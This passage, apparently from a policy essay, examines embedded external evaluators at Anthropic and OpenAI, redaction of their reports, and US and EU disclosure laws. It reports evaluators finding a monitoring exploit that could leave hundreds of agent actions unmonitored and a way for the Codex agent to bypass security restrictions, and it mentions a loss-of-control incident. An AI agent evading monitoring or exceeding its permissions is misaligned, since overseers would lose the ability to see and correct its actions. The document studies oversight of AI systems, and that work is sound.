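METR and Redwood Research did a similar exercise at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators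 could not independently disclose that it had done so.

The two organisations' investigation of the Hugging Face incident took six days on site instead of the planned two, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits. But the evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

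These visits give more direct evidence of a developer's care than a model test does, because they check whether safeguards work in daily use. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may prefer to commission such reviews when they expect good results. Both monitoring exercises produced embarrassing findings, which is some evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't choosing only reviews they expected to pass.

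### Whether the September pledges were kept

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team and giving it ongoing access, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI. By late November, Anthropic had carried out most of its pledge, while OpenAI had carried out only part of its own.

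Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people and that METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team can't see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers, and doesn't routinely see the design of the models. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic also has a middle tier of evaluators that can publish without approval but see less, and a lower tier that includes SecureBio.

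OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of each. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and its monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo will send six people for four months to look for signs that models work against their developer.

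Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. It can talk only to employees OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

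This last condition could matter a great deal if an employee told Apollo about something like the message board that one OpenAI team noticed in May. Apollo would have to find it in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman offered. OpenAI may still widen access, since it describes the pilot as a first phase.

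The arrangements differ most in what happens when a developer wants to leave something out:

| Arrangement | Who chooses what to test | Main access | Who decides on publication | What an omission costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, before release | The institute | The model | The institute or the developer, depending on the study | Little, unless the institute publishes the result |
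| Frontier Risk Report | METR | Internal models and company information | METR, but a company can redact or withdraw | Nothing if it withdraws; a note if METR thinks a cut is highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | METR, with narrow redactions | METR can publicly call a cut excessive |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, within agreed claims | Selected models, records and staff | Apollo, but OpenAI can limit the evidence | Apollo can explain how it weakens the conclusions |

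It is harder to tell who pays, because the public accounts of these agreements give few details. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and let it use their models for free. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. According to Charnock and colleagues, these require evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the result. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to publish doesn't meet the first condition. Commercial ties are a concern with Goodfire, because Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour.

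### A conclusion without its evidence

Two further reviews of Anthropic, which METR published on November 5, show how much redaction can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement let METR disclose the redactions, so it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

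The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checks Anthropic's August report against a private version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement may well be true, but a reader couldn't have known how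 close the estimate was to two. An outsider noticed this by reading both versions, and no extra model test would have revealed it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. That is a good reason to hide what causes the speed-up, but a weaker one for leaving out the company's own doubts about a number it has published. McCandlish adds that this project was separate from the embedded team, so it isn't evidence of how well the new arrangement works.

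### What the law makes visible

All these agreements are voluntary. The laws that apply to the same developers mostly require them to describe or summarise their safety work, and regulators see more of it than the public does.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Have qualified outsiders evaluate its most capable models | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
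| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments | The public |
| California SB 53 | Summarise its assessments of risk from internal use | A state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework that explains how it uses third parties | The public |
| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year | The developer and its auditor, at least |
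| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | The public sees the framework; the state gets the reports |
| White House accord | Work with independent auditors or evaluators | Whatever the company and evaluator agree to publish |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". It exempts a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Developers may be able to use the second exemption for some time, because few organisations can do this work.

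California's SB 53 comes closest to covering a model like IM1, which OpenAI never intended to sell. A large developer that assesses whether its own use of its models could cause a catastrophe must send a summary of the result to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A developer that assesses less has less to report, although its published framework must explain how it handles this risk. Buyers may learn nothing from the summary, since it goes to the state.

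Illinois SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the relevant section of the law. The audit can establish that a developer has the required framework, but not that the framework is strict enough. Zhu found that companies can weaken their frameworks, sometimes without saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

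Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405 proposed a register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. SB 813 proposed that approved private bodies certify developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. That protection can appeal more to unsafe developers than to safe ones. In the earlier liability example, lawsuits cost an unsafe developer 50 on average and a safe one 2. If a certificate removed that cost, applying would be worth 20 to an unsafe developer with a 40% chance of passing, but only 1.9 to a safe one with a 95% chance. With a certification fee of 10, only unsafe developers would apply. To attract safe developers, the certificate would also need to bring in customers, since customers are worth as much to a safe developer as to an unsafe one.

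Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September, but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have influenced OpenAI, which cited it when announcing its four evaluators. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. California sued the company that week, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

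### Which rule would fix which problem

None of the duties in the table requires a developer to disclose how many times it ran a test before a model passed. Registering tests in advance would address that. A developer would give a third party the name of the test, the version of the model and the pass mark before running anything, then publish the result whatever it was.

A developer could get around a register by rehearsing, for example by trying ten versions in private and registering only the one that passed. If a version that passes once always passes again, the registered pass is no stronger evidence than the best of ten hidden attempts, and the chance that the developer is unsafe stays at about 30%. If the earlier pass was pure luck, the registered attempt is a fresh test, and passing it lowers the chance to 15%. A register therefore works best when an outsider holds the questions and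 the developer can't rehearse. An embedded evaluator could also check the register against the company's logs. METR's work at OpenAI includes evaluation records from one large training run, which might be enough to count the attempts in that run but not elsewhere.

A disclosure rule works against developers that avoid learning bad news only if it requires them to test as well as to report the results. The EU Code partly does this by requiring signatories to have their models evaluated. SB 53, one of the American rules, mainly requires developers to report what they did under frameworks they wrote themselves. Neither approach covers faults that nobody has thought to test for. Embedded evaluators are more likely to find these because they can investigate anything odd in the records instead of working through a list. The two-stage approval model would go further by limiting how many people could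 use a product until a trial had shown its effects.

The remedy for auditors who want to please the company that hires them is to pay them independently, which was part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful. In Illinois, the developer still hires the auditor. But METR's experience suggests that independent payment isn't enough. METR took no fee for the Frontier Risk Report and still avoided upsetting the companies, because it needed them to grant it access again. A legal right of access would address this problem better than a central fund, and a regulator could remove the fear of losing future access by assigning evaluators to developers.

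### Objections to outside scrutiny

Companies worry that embedded evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. For instance, some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised. In the OpenAI exercise, the evaluators worked on company devices that never left the building. Employees can pose a greater risk of leaks than evaluators, since they may be free to move straight to a competitor.

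The legal risk is harder to remove. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes could end up in court the same way. While assessments are voluntary, careless developers can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators, leaving it to the careful developers that invite them. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear it. If a rule required every large developer to be assessed, the risk would at least not fall only on volunteers.

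Test questions can also leak. An evaluator who runs private tests on the developer's own systems may reveal the questions to the developer, and Truong and colleagues' theory implies that a continuous programme would run out of secret questions faster than an occasional one. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this by studying records of what models have already done, since later training can't change past behaviour. The developer could keep fewer records, though, so evaluators would also need to check what it logs.

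Outside testing is a bigger burden for evaluators than for developers, because evaluators are few and may have to drop other work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Suppose a company's records contain ten signs of a serious problem and evaluators can read 1% of the records, chosen at random. They would have a 90% chance of missing all ten signs, and an 11% chance even if they read 20% of the records. Evaluators don't choose at random, so they should do better than this, but a clean report from a small team is still weak evidence about what the team didn't examine.

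The danger of false reassurance is greatest when the public learns only that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, covering their evidence, their limitations and any recommendations the developer hasn't acted on. Some researchers, including Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), want AI oversight to borrow from industries where on-site inspection is routine. American regulators, for example, keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Those inspectors can compel a company to let them in, whereas most AI evaluators need the developer's permission.

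No outcome data yet show that external evaluation, embedded or not, reduces harm. The laws are too new, and the few pilots had no comparison group. Incidents may well fall in 2027, but after a year as bad as 2026 they might have fallen anyway, as food poisoning did in Los Angeles. The pilots do show that outsiders can find flaws that companies had missed, but it is less certain that companies fix them. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its safeguards in actual use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary.
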